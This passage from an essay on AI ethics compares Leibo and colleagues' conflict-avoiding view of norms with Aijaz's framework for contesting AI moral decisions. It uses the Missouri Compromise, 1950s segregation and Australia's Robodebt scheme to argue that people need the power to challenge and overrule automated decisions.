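Keeping the peace and correcting a wrong can require opposite actions. In 1820 the Missouri Compromise admitted one slave state and one free state to the Union, and it helped prevent a civil war for a generation while slavery expanded. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to avoid provoking destructive conflict, and they mention enforced school desegregation as one way a society can hold together without agreement. Their account therefore allows some norms to override local ones, but it doesn't explain how to recognise which norms should. A system that adapted to local custom in Mississippi in 1950 would have learned to keep Black and white customers apart. Anderson would say that the customers' refusal to accept this was the most important thing for the system to learn.

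Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, starts instead with someone who wants to challenge a decision. She defines an artificial moral agent as an AI system presented as making moral judgments, for example about who should get a loan or urgent medical care. Aijaz lists five grounds for a challenge. The system may have acted wrongly according to some ethical theory, relied on false or biased information, failed to explain its decision, produced results that nobody intended, or left people unable to give it feedback, interrupt it or overrule it. She holds that human decisions must take precedence.

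This is close to what the pragmatists want, because it protects the power to reverse a norm as well as to complain about it. Aijaz relies on familiar ethical theories and says little about how people would get the power to overrule a system its owner wanted to keep. But she identifies the stage at which such challenges usually fail. A system may make millions of decisions about individuals before anyone contests it, and a harm becomes much easier to contest once it visibly affects a whole community.

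Australia's Robodebt programme shows how long that can take, even though it used simple arithmetic and not AI. From 2015 the government automatically compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. It spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight, so many people with irregular work appeared to have claimed too much, and they had to prove that they owed nothing. The government wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. Many assumed at first that the mistake was their own. At the start of 2017 some of them began collecting their stories online under the name "Not My Debt", and it became clear that the method was at fault. The government stopped averaging incomes only in November 2019, when it conceded a court case brought by one recipient.

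The recipients won even though they had no labour to withhold, which supports those who trust in rights. But they also had a lot of help from other people. Some staff at the welfare agency had warned that the debts were wrong, and lawyers, journalists and a tribunal member had explained why the method was unlawful. A fully automated agency would have had no staff to give that warning.
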